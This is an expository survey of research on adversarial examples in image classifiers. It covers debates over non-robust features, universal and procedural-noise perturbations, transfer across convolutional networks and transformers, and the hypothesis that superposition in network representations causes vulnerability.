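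Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing the flaws of individual networks will not make adversarial examples disappear. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations support their account of transfer, since networks learned nothing useful from the perturbations that failed to transfer. This reply is fair, because retraining cannot show that non-robust features cause every adversarial example. It shows that such features exist in the data and suffice for some generalisation, but each experiment covers only the perturbations used in it.

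Whether networks trained on fixed targets learn non-robust features in preference to robust ones evidently depends on the attack and the network. Engstrom and colleagues argued in their reply that they do, citing 43.7% agreement with the true labels against 16.2% with the shifted ones. When Nakkiran used ordinary perturbations at the L-infinity budget, the network agreed more often with the shifted labels (40.4%) than with the true ones (23.7%). With an L2 budget of 2.5, five times the original, it agreed with the shifted labels 27.3% of the time and the true ones 33.2%.

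Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is so broad that every data set has one. For any robust feature, one can construct another function that has the same value on all real images but changes greatly when those images are altered slightly, and this function counts as a useful, non-robust feature. Whether a data set has non-robust features in a meaningful sense therefore depends both on the data and on which functions a network is likely to learn.

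Goh raised a related problem in a comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). Adding a robust, useful feature to a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that is useful but not robust, because the useless part makes the sum easy to reverse. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows this but pointed out that the fixed-target experiment rules it out as an explanation of their result. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so the new network would attach the useful part to the wrong class and fail on clean images. Goh also looked for the kind of feature the definition was meant to capture, using a linear classifier of trucks and frogs. None of the basic patterns of variation in the images was both fragile and very useful, but adding up many fragile, barely useful patterns produced a feature that was both.

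### Does the new network copy the old one?

The labels in the second experiment come from a trained network's predictions, so the new network might be copying the old one. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that this can happen without any perturbation. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, labelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 images it had labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. In another version, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits. A second network trained only on the clothing pictures and those labels then classified real digits with 91.04% accuracy.

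Wallace concluded that the second experiment is a case of distillation, the training of one model to imitate another. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the features transferred between the networks must work on real photographs, as their own hypothesis holds. They also cited Nakkiran's perturbed images, whose labels matched the first network's predictions just as well, but the new network learned nothing from them about the true classes. Consistency with the first network's predictions is therefore not enough for the new network to learn those classes. Still, Wallace's results show that networks can learn from wrong labels without adversarial examples, and that a trained network's mistakes contain a good deal of information about what it learned.

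A linear classifier shows how such learning can work. Let $w$ be its weights, and perturb each of $n$ images $x_i$ by a length $\epsilon$ towards a random target $t_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The first training step of a new linear classifier, starting from zero, adds up the perturbed images multiplied by their targets:

$$\sum_i t_i\left(x_i+\epsilon t_i\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right)=\sum_i t_i x_i+\epsilon n\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

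The images are added with random signs and mostly cancel, so the first sum grows only with $\sqrt n$. The perturbations all add up in the direction of $w$, so the second sum grows with $n$. For 50,000 images that are each about 14 away from the average image, roughly as in CIFAR-10, and a perturbation budget of 0.5, the second sum is about eight times as long as the first. The new classifier therefore ends up close to the old one, even though each perturbation is tiny compared with its image.

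Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki proved, under certain assumptions, that networks with one hidden layer can learn to classify clean images from mislabelled adversarial examples. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) assumes that the training images are all perpendicular to one another. Even perturbations of a few pixels then contain enough information about the classes for a network to learn from, and the decision boundary learned from the perturbed images matches the one learned from clean images except in certain regions. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) drops this assumption but requires a very wide network. It proves that a network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on correctly labelled clean images.

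The second theorem covers two classes, a last layer that stays fixed during training, and new labels drawn at random. Results with fixed targets, where every image in a class gets the same new label, are harder to explain. In the linear calculation, the visible differences between the classes would then also add up, but in the wrong direction, and would outweigh the perturbations unless the perturbation budget exceeded half the distance between the class averages. In the example with two Gaussian clouds, further training can reverse this outcome if the non-robust direction has little enough noise.

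### Learning the features without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 images from the features of a robust network and of an ordinary one, as in the first experiment, and trained networks on them with four objectives: ordinary classification, contrastive learning (recognising two altered copies of the same picture), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original images. The lowest ratio across the four objectives was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones.

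Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training and are not truly useful. The disagreement is partly about the definition of "useful", because Ilyas and colleagues had claimed only that the features predict labels. The way the images are made may also explain some of the gap between kinds of training. A non-robust image looks like its starting point, an unrelated picture or noise, with faint traces of the labelled class on top. Those traces help a network predict the label but are little help in filling in hidden patches. The result still matters for the original claim that these features are as natural to a network as ears or a tail, since networks learn about ears and tails under all four training objectives.

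The result also limits the explanation of transfer. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between networks with different training objectives, even when the architecture was the same. However, the universal perturbations from ImageNet classifiers that halved the accuracy of CLIP encoders did transfer between objectives, though at a larger budget of 12/255.

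Li and colleagues then used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, to retest the robustness of networks trained on the rebuilt images. At the original L2 budget of 0.5, a supervised network kept 18.93% accuracy, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, networks trained on images from a different robust model kept only 3.52% under supervised training and 0.23% under contrastive learning. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

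### Are the two kinds of feature separate?

The original experiments treat robust and non-robust features as separable. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns rather than to unrelated quirks of the data set. For example, a non-robust feature might respond to the texture of a dog's nose within the shape of the whole dog, rather than to a faint artefact that happens to appear in pictures of dogs.

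To test this, they trained networks on fixed-target adversarial examples, so that only non-robust features helped, and tested them on images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should be no better than chance, and probably worse, because training had tied robust features to the wrong labels. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice the chance level of 11.1%. On CIFAR-10 it was only 11.1% to 14.3%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the evidence from that dataset is weak.

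Another possible reading is that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, discussed below, reports evidence that they do. But if nobody can rebuild a picture of a dog from robust features without including non-robust ones, that also suggests the two are entangled. On a rival account, the overlap is inside the network, where many features share too few dimensions (superposition).

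From entanglement, Springer and colleagues predicted that if many networks share larger, meaningful patterns but each network uses its own small parts of them, perturbations computed on a slightly robust network should transfer better than those computed on an ordinary one. As predicted, targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong class, hardly transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 but often succeeded when the source network had been adversarially trained on tiny perturbations, with an L2 norm of at most about 1/16. For attacks that aim at any wrong class, the advantage shrank again when the training perturbations were allowed to be larger.

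### Sorting features from flaws

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how many adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 exploit features and how many exploit flaws of one network. For each network under attack, they trained four more with the same design and different random starting weights. They measured how far an adversarial perturbation moved the average prediction of these four, and divided this by the typical distance between the predictions for clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the other networks also predict a different class. A value near 0 means that the perturbation works only on the network under attack, which the paper calls an "adversarial bug".

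The mix depends on how large a perturbation is allowed. At an L-infinity limit of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful adversarial examples had a value below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Standard attacks on an ordinary network at that limit therefore hardly ever rely on flaws specific to that network. For an adversarially trained network, the share was still 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

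The two kinds also behave differently. When Crawford and colleagues applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples built by Nakkiran's method kept theirs only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% but did not make the features more robust. The average L2 change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

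The method counts anything that fools the other four networks as a feature. A flaw shared by every network of this design would be mistaken for a property of the data, so the proportions above are best read as lower limits on the role of flaws. Retraining can help separate shared flaws from properties of the data, because a new network would not learn to classify real photographs from a flaw unrelated to them.

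Crawford and colleagues also repeated those retraining experiments. They obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets, close to the original result, and 33.4% with fixed targets, ten points below the original. Springer and colleagues had reached only 21.9% with fixed targets. The effect is real, but its size varies a good deal with the details of training.

Their repetition of the first experiment gave a less favourable result. A network trained on rebuilt images kept 42.2% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained one kept 61.6%. Li and colleagues had suspected a weakness that robust features do not protect against. Private flaws could be such a weakness, but only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 had a value below 0.1. The network had apparently learned non-robust features again, from images that were supposed to contain none.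 When Crawford and colleagues used this network to rebuild the images a second time, the results looked more like an ordinary network's than a robust one's. Removing non-robust features from a data set is evidently much harder than the first experiment suggested, because a new network can learn its own non-robust features from the same images.

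## What universal perturbations contain

Ilyas and colleagues suggested that universal perturbations may also be non-robust features. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* by repeating the retraining experiment with universal perturbations. A new network learned far less from these than from input-specific perturbations, even though the universal ones looked more meaningful to people.

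### Patterns a person can recognise

Park and colleagues studied targeted perturbations, which aim at one chosen class $t$. They computed both kinds with projected gradient descent and the same budget, so the only difference was the number of images on which a perturbation had to work. For $K$ images they solved

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,t\big).$$

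The resulting perturbation is input-specific when $K=1$ and universal when $K$ is large. The images came from 60 ImageNet classes, which the researchers grouped into ten categories, such as dogs, birds, trucks and fungi. Their ResNet-18 classified 95.7% of clean test images correctly. The L2 budget was about three quarters of the one in the 2017 study of universal perturbations.

When magnified, the input-specific perturbations look like noise, while the universal ones contain shapes that resemble dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms and the outlines of cars. To test whether the network responds to these shapes, the researchers cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels out of a perturbation and tested each one alone. The patches that looked most like the target class were also the ones that most often made the network predict it. Under the L2 budget, the researchers first scaled the patches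 to equal strength so that stronger patches had no advantage. They judged the resemblance themselves, and a blind test with other viewers would be better evidence.

They also shifted each perturbation horizontally and vertically before adding it to an image. After shifts of more than eight pixels, input-specific perturbations produced the target class 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance, while universal perturbations kept some of their effect.

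This difference is less surprising than it looks. Let $T$ be a shift. A shifted photograph $T(x)$ is still an ordinary photograph, so a universal perturbation $\delta$ should work on it. Shifting the whole perturbed image back gives

$$T^{-1}\big(T(x)+\delta\big)=x+T^{-1}(\delta).$$

If the network gives roughly the same label to an image and its shifted copy, the shifted perturbation $T^{-1}(\delta)$ must fool the network on $x$. Any universal perturbation for such a network should therefore remain effective when shifted, whether or not it contains anything a person would recognise.

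In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations that were nearly perpendicular to one another and concluded that they were diverse. However, when Park and colleagues computed several perturbations for the same class, the results looked alike. Perpendicular perturbations can have much the same content, because a bird's head in one corner of an image and the same head in another corner are perpendicular as lists of pixel values.

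### What a new network learns from them

For the retraining experiment, the researchers chose a random target class for each training image, added a universal perturbation for that class and changed the label to match. They kept only the images on which the perturbation worked, and cut the comparison set of input-specific examples to the same size. The table shows how accurately new networks trained on each set classified unaltered test images, where guessing would give 10%.

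| Images and budget | Trained on input-specific perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-class ImageNet, L2 budget 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten-class ImageNet, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Universal perturbations therefore contain only a little information that predicts the true classes. For comparison, a ResNet-18 that keeps its random starting weights in every layer but the last classifies more than 30% of images correctly.

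Some of this small signal may come from robust features, which can leak into the new labels when the targets are random. When Park and colleagues instead relabelled each class as the next one, accuracy under the L-infinity budget fell from 26.5% to at most 19.1%. They also trained only a linear classifier on the relabelled images, using features from networks that had already learned the ten classes. It reached 22.3% with features from an adversarially trained network and 36.9% with features from an ordinary one. Leakage could explain much of the signal, but probably not all of it.

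A pattern that people can recognise, such as the bird heads, can evidently still be non-robust. An ordinary network responded more and more strongly as the researchers enlarged the universal perturbations, while an adversarially trained network did not respond even to the enlarged ones.

Park and colleagues then varied $K$, the number of images on which each perturbation had to work:

| Images per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
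|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The useful signal is mostly gone by 32 images, but recognisable shapes become obvious only at about 64, so shapes replacing the signal doesn't fully explain its loss. Having several images share one budget doesn't fully explain it either. Perturbations computed for single images with half the budget gave 76.6% accuracy, far more than the 57.1% from perturbations computed for pairs with the full budget. Restricting the images to a single class raised accuracy only to 23.9%, and restricting them further to a single breed raised it only to 27.1%.

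Lack of variety is a plausible explanation. Each input-specific perturbation has to work on its own image, so thousands of them may display many of the patterns a network associates with birds. Universal perturbations for "bird" repeat a few patterns, and a new network can fit the relabelled images by learning only those. Using more separate universal perturbations helped only slightly, as one would expect if they mostly repeat one another.

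Universal perturbations also transferred less well than input-specific ones. The researchers took images that a perturbation had pushed into the target class on one ResNet-18 and tested them on a second ResNet-18 with different starting weights and on a VGG-16. For every target class, the input-specific perturbations succeeded more often on the new networks.

The evidence that input-specific perturbations exploit useful features of the data therefore doesn't automatically apply to universal ones. Recognisable content isn't necessarily useful either. If a pattern looks like a bird and makes one network output "bird", another network trained on it may still learn very little about birds.

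### When the image acts like noise

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of perturbation without any retraining. They gave a VGG-19 a photograph $a$, a perturbation $b$ on its own, and the sum $c=a+b$. Each input produces a list of 1,000 class scores, $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_c$. They then computed the correlation of each separate list with the combined one, for example

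$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a,L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a}\sigma_{L_c}},$$

which is 1 when the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation.

To check the measure, the researchers added together pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of those cases, the sum's scores correlated more strongly with that photograph's scores than with the other's. Random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range changed a photograph's scores only slightly, and the correlation between the scores with and without noise was 0.91.

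A universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" reversed this pattern. The scores for the perturbed photograph correlated with those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the clean photograph. In effect, the photograph acted as noise added to the perturbation. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the photograph, though less strongly.

With input-specific perturbations, by contrast, the scores for the combined image still resembled those for the photograph, even though the top label had changed. The perturbation alone produced scores only weakly related to those for the combined image. An input-specific perturbation therefore works by interacting with the photograph it was made for. This is compatible with the retraining results, because a signal that is faint in each image can still add up over thousands of training images.

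If photographs act only as background noise to a universal perturbation, it should hardly matter which photographs are used to compute it. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted universal perturbations for GoogLeNet from ImageNet photographs and from three unrelated collections. On average, the ImageNet perturbations pushed 59.9% of test images into the target class, and the others pushed between 58.9% and 60.0%. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so some resemblance to photographs still matters.

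Their transfer results help to reconcile Park and colleagues' findings with the earlier studies. A "sea lion" perturbation made for ResNet-152 changed 42.4% of GoogLeNet's labels, but GoogLeNet labelled only 0.07% of the images as sea lions. Between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, the share labelled as sea lions was 13.7% in one direction and 44.5% in the other. Park and colleagues counted only images that reached the target class, whereas the fooling rates in the 2017 study counted every change of label. A perturbation's ability to change labels transfers fairly well between networks, but its association with a particular class mostly does not, even though a person can make out shapes like sea lions in these perturbations.

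The model may also be responding to something other than the shapes a person sees. Huang and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on CLIP encoders, and many of the perturbations look like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering. They conclude that the patterns people see in these perturbations differ greatly from those the models recognise.

### Waves and computer-graphics noise

Since different networks share a weakness to disruption, a suitable pattern may not need to be computed from any network. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, derived such a pattern from the way convolution works. If a convolutional filter has weights $h_k$ and the input is a regular wave $e^{i\omega x}$, the output at position $x$ is

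$$\sum_k h_k\,e^{i\omega(x-k)}=\Big(\sum_k h_k\,e^{-i\omega k}\Big)e^{i\omega x}.$$

When a convolution is applied to a wave, the output is the same wave multiplied by a number that depends only on its frequency $\omega$. In a stack of convolutional layers, each layer multiplies the wave again. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that if the layers are linear and the image wraps around at its edges, the input that the stack amplifies most is a single wave, with some mixture of colours. Layers that shrink the image mix a few frequencies together. Real networks also contain ReLUs and other non-linear parts, which the proof doesn't cover.

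The researchers therefore tried single waves as universal perturbations, choosing only the frequency and using only the labels the network returned. The same wave changed between 34.6% and 49.7% of labels on each of four convolutional ImageNet networks at an L-infinity budget of 10/255, while random noise changed between 8.2% and 11.5%. The best ready-made perturbations from the 2017 study changed between 45.5% and 64.8%, so a plain striped pattern has much of the effect of an optimised perturbation. On CIFAR-10, with a separate frequency for each network, the waves changed between 50.7% and 82.3% of labels. They had almost no effect on three of the four networks trained on MNIST, even at three times the budget.

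Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) used two kinds of pattern from computer graphics in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*. Perlin noise looks like marbling or wood grain, and Gabor noise looks like scattered patches of stripes. Each kind has four parameters. They drew 1,000 patterns of each kind at random and added them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16/255.

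The error rates here include images that the network already got wrong. Inception v3 had an error rate of 22.3% on clean images and about 27% on images with random noise. Half of the Perlin noise patterns raised it above 57.7%, and the most effective one raised it to 73.2%. The same pattern produced error rates of 86.7% on VGG-19 and 45.9% on a network that had undergone a form of adversarial training.

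These patterns contain no particular class. About 90% of the Gabor patterns sent at most 9% of images to any one label, whereas the optimised perturbations of 2017 produced a few dominant labels. There were exceptions, including a Gabor pattern that made the network label 37.8% of the images it fooled as "window screen". A perturbation can thus be universal because it resembles some class, or because it overwhelms the network with stripes and edges that belong to no class. Co and colleagues favour the second explanation for their patterns, which look like the perturbations that Khrulkov and Oseledets computed from early layers.

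Researchers disagree about which frequencies make universal perturbations effective. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, attribute their success to networks' sensitivity to high-frequency content. Tsuzuku and Sato found that ImageNet networks are most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and that the 2017 perturbations are concentrated there. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) partly supports this finding, since perturbations confined to middle frequencies matched or exceeded the fooling rates of ordinary ones on every convolutional network tested.

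### Convolution, shifts and texture

Tsuzuku and Sato trained fully connected networks, in which every unit uses every input value, on the same small images. These networks mostly lacked the sensitivity to waves, which supports Tsuzuku and Sato's derivation of it from convolution. But fully connected networks usually classify photographs much less accurately than convolutional ones, so they may have learned fewer of the patterns that the waves disturb.

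A related explanation is that convolutional networks respond to a pattern wherever it appears. Take a grey image of $n$ pixels with a single dot, which is white (+1) in one class and black (−1) in the other. A classifier that knows where the dot will be can place its boundary at an L2 distance of 1 from both images. A linear classifier that must give the same score wherever the dot lies has to weight all pixels equally, so it detects only the average brightness. Darkening every pixel by $1/n$ cancels the white dot, and the L2 size of this change is

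$$\sqrt{n\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 0.0045. The same darkening works wherever the white dot lies, so shift invariance here produces an adversarial perturbation that is both tiny and shared across images. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, proved that shift-invariant neural networks have adversarial examples in this two-image case. They also found that shift invariance reduced robustness on real data.

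Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) showed this effect in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. They trained small networks to distinguish an image with a vertical stripe from one with a horizontal stripe. The perturbation for the convolutional network had stripes all over the image, while the one for a fully connected network had mainly a single stripe in the centre, where the stripes in the training images were. A perturbation only half as large was enough to change the convolutional network's prediction.

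An attacker can exploit this by repeating a small pattern across the image. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) tested increasingly fine textures. With perturbations made from only ten images, raising the texture scale from 1 to 8 increased the fooling rate from 22.0% to 71.7%. With 1,000 images, the same change increased the rate from 80.3% to 92.7%, but at a scale of 32 it fell to 54.0%, so the pattern can be too fine.

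Repeated patterns are textures, which suggests another possible cause. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) argued that convolutional networks rely on texture more than shape. It introduced a training set that redraws each ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that the original texture no longer helps. If reliance on texture caused universal perturbations, networks that rely more on shape should resist them better. *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2019) found no marked improvement in such networks. The texture bias itself is also disputed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion by suppressing one kind of feature at a time. Even if the bias is real, it would not explain why such a faint texture can outweigh the rest of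 the picture.

### Do transformers share the weakness?

Universal perturbations don't require convolution, as the results on CLIP encoders showed. Benz and colleagues attacked two vision transformers directly at a budget of 10/255 and raised their error rates to 84.8% and 93.9%, about the same as for convolutional networks. The perturbations contain a grid of tiles that matches the transformers' patches.

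Perturbations computed on convolutional networks, however, barely affected these transformers. The transformers' error rates were 9.3% and 10.7% on clean images and between 11.6% and 13.5% on perturbed ones. Perturbations computed on transformers caused convolutional networks to make errors on between 21.2% and 46.4% of images. The patterns that disrupt convolutional networks are therefore partly specific to them.

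The results for MLP-Mixer, a design with neither convolution nor the attention mechanism of transformers, are harder to interpret. Universal perturbations from each of the other networks raised its error rate above 95%, but input-specific perturbations from the same networks transferred to it much less well. Benz and colleagues had no explanation, and the result needs to be replicated before it can support a theory.

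Studies of how transformers respond to waves also differ in their findings. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) found that an ordinarily trained transformer was highly sensitive to high-frequency waves, and reduced this sensitivity by changing the training. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) found a transformer insensitive to most waves, but a convolutional network also trained on a very large data set was just as insensitive. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that the data, the training method and the architecture all affect which frequencies disturb a network. The mathematics of convolution explains why waves are a natural weakness, but training evidently helps determine which waves do harm.

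A perturbation computed on one transformer can also work on others. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied seven transformers that turn images of human tissue into lists of features. Using 900 images and a single model, they computed one perturbation, with a budget of 20/255, to make the features of the altered images as different as possible from those of the originals. It reduced the accuracy of a classifier using that model's features from 97.4% to 12.3% on nine types of tissue. With features from two models that played no part in computing the perturbation, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5% and from 96.4% to 48.7%. Random noise within the same budget had almost no effect.

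Wang and colleagues infer that the models all learned to represent tissue similarly. But the models also have similar architectures and learned from similar images, and the perturbation often shows a grid that lines up with the patches. Testing models with different patch sizes would help show how much of the shared weakness comes from the grid and how much from what the models learned about tissue.

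## Experiments on internal representations

The pathology study provided indirect evidence of shared representations, but other researchers have examined representations directly. Their leading hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can exploit the overlap.

### Superposition and interference

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called its activations. Many interpretability researchers assume that a layer represents each feature it detects, such as fur or a wheel, by a direction in the space of activations. Ilyas and colleagues used the word "feature" more broadly, for any function that turns an image into a number.

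A layer with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions. If it represents more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap, and researchers call this superposition. Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and let $a_i$ be the strength of that feature in the current image. The activations are then $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. To find out how active feature $j$ is, a later layer can project $h$ onto $v_j$:

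$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The result is feature $j$'s own activation plus the activations of all the other features, each weighted by its overlap with feature $j$. This weighted sum over the other features is the interference, and it stays small on ordinary images because most features are inactive on any one image.

An attacker can make the interference from other features large. Suppose feature $j$ has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features, and the attacker shifts each of those by 0.05 in whichever direction raises the readout. The readout then rises by 0.5, whereas shifts with random signs would typically change it by 0.05. The calculation is the same as that of Goodfellow and colleagues, with overlaps in place of weights.

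### Toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this idea on a very small network that compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

The inputs are the features, so the entries of $W^\top W$ give every overlap exactly. Researchers can also control the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature is zero in the data. If each feature is usually zero, two features are rarely nonzero at the same time, and the trained network represents more of them in the same space.

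As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. A short calculation suggests why. If $n$ features are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the row of $W^\top W$ for one feature has length $\sqrt{n/m}$. Ignoring the ReLU, an attack along that row changes the feature's readout by $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the perturbation's length, so the squared error grows in proportion to $n/m$.

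Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity, and the networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Networks whose features were arranged in opposite pairs were the exception. Activating one feature in a pair gives a negative readout for the other, which the ReLU sets to zero, so this kind of overlap does little harm.

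They then trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In the example they examined in detail, the average overlap was twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already reported a brief trial with the same outcome, though eliminating superposition required attacks with a norm 80% of the input's.

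In these toy models, superposition and vulnerability affect each other. The evidence that superposition affects vulnerability is slightly weaker, because Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by changing the data, so the networks they compared also had different inputs. They argue that this difference should hide the effect rather than create it, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. The robust networks also resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps between features matters as well as their number.

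The toy networks don't classify inputs, however, and "vulnerable" means only that their reconstruction gets worse. By the calculation above, storing 100 features in 20 dimensions lets an attacker change a readout about 2.2 times as much as without superposition, which seems too little to explain why an imperceptible change can overturn a confident prediction. Gorton and Lewis reply that the damage can build up from layer to layer, but their toy model has only one compressed layer.

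### Measuring superposition in real networks

In ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, because nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier and they could not set its level of superposition. They took ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders.

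A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Gorton and Lewis allowed 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. At each setting, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. They reason that superposition makes reconstruction harder, because there are more features to learn and the features overlap, which makes them harder to tell apart. They could think of no change other than reduced superposition that would lower the error.

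Robust networks could have lower reconstruction error for a reason other than reduced superposition. A layer of 500 neurons in which each neuron represents its own feature has no superposition, but if 100 features are active in each image, an autoencoder limited to 32 directions per image will reconstruct the layer badly. If adversarial training cut the number of active features to 30, the error would fall sharply without any change in overlap. This is a plausible effect of adversarial training, since a network that stops responding to fragile patterns responds to fewer patterns overall. The reconstruction error therefore shows that robust networks have simpler activations, but not that their features overlap less. The paper also lists layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which belong to the larger ResNet-50, so it is unclear which network the researchers measured.

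Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary directions were active. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 on average and images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. Such an increase is expected if attacks work through interference, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might respond the same way to anything unfamiliar, and the comparison included no random noise. A one-step attack raised the count only to 128.

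Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders differently and got a more complicated answer. Let $p_i$ be the share of the autoencoder's total activation that belongs to direction $i$. Their number of "effective features" is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Ten equally active directions give $F=10$. If one direction has 91% of the activation and nine others have 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.6. The researchers count a layer as being in superposition when $F$ exceeds its number of neurons. In toy models, where they knew the true amount, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

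Whether adversarial training increased or reduced $F$ depended on how hard the task was for the network, although it should reduce $F$ everywhere if superposition causes vulnerability. On simple two-class tasks, adversarial training increased $F$ by up to a factor of two. On ten-class tasks, it reduced $F$ by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers gained up to four times as many.

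The two studies may be compatible, because ImageNet has a thousand classes and a ResNet-18 trained on it could have too little capacity. But if a network can become more robust while adding features, less superposition is not a general requirement for robustness. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that $F$ counts features without measuring their overlaps, so a robust network might hold more features but arrange them in a way that leaves it less vulnerable. Bereska and colleagues also warn that the counts depend on the autoencoder's settings and mean little except in comparisons. They propose testing the hypothesis more directly by restricting superposition in a real network and seeing whether it becomes more robust.

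### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these measurement problems by studying the last layer of a classifier. In that layer, each class $c$ has a weight vector $w_c$ and a score $w_c^\top h$. Researchers can read the weight vectors from the network and compute how much they overlap.

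In their artificial task, the network receives several numbers as evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the input $x$ with a matrix $W_e$, so that $h=W_e x$, and then computes a score for each class. When there are more classes than dimensions in $h$, the vectors that represent the classes have to overlap. The correct label is known after any perturbation, so the researchers could count an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct label.

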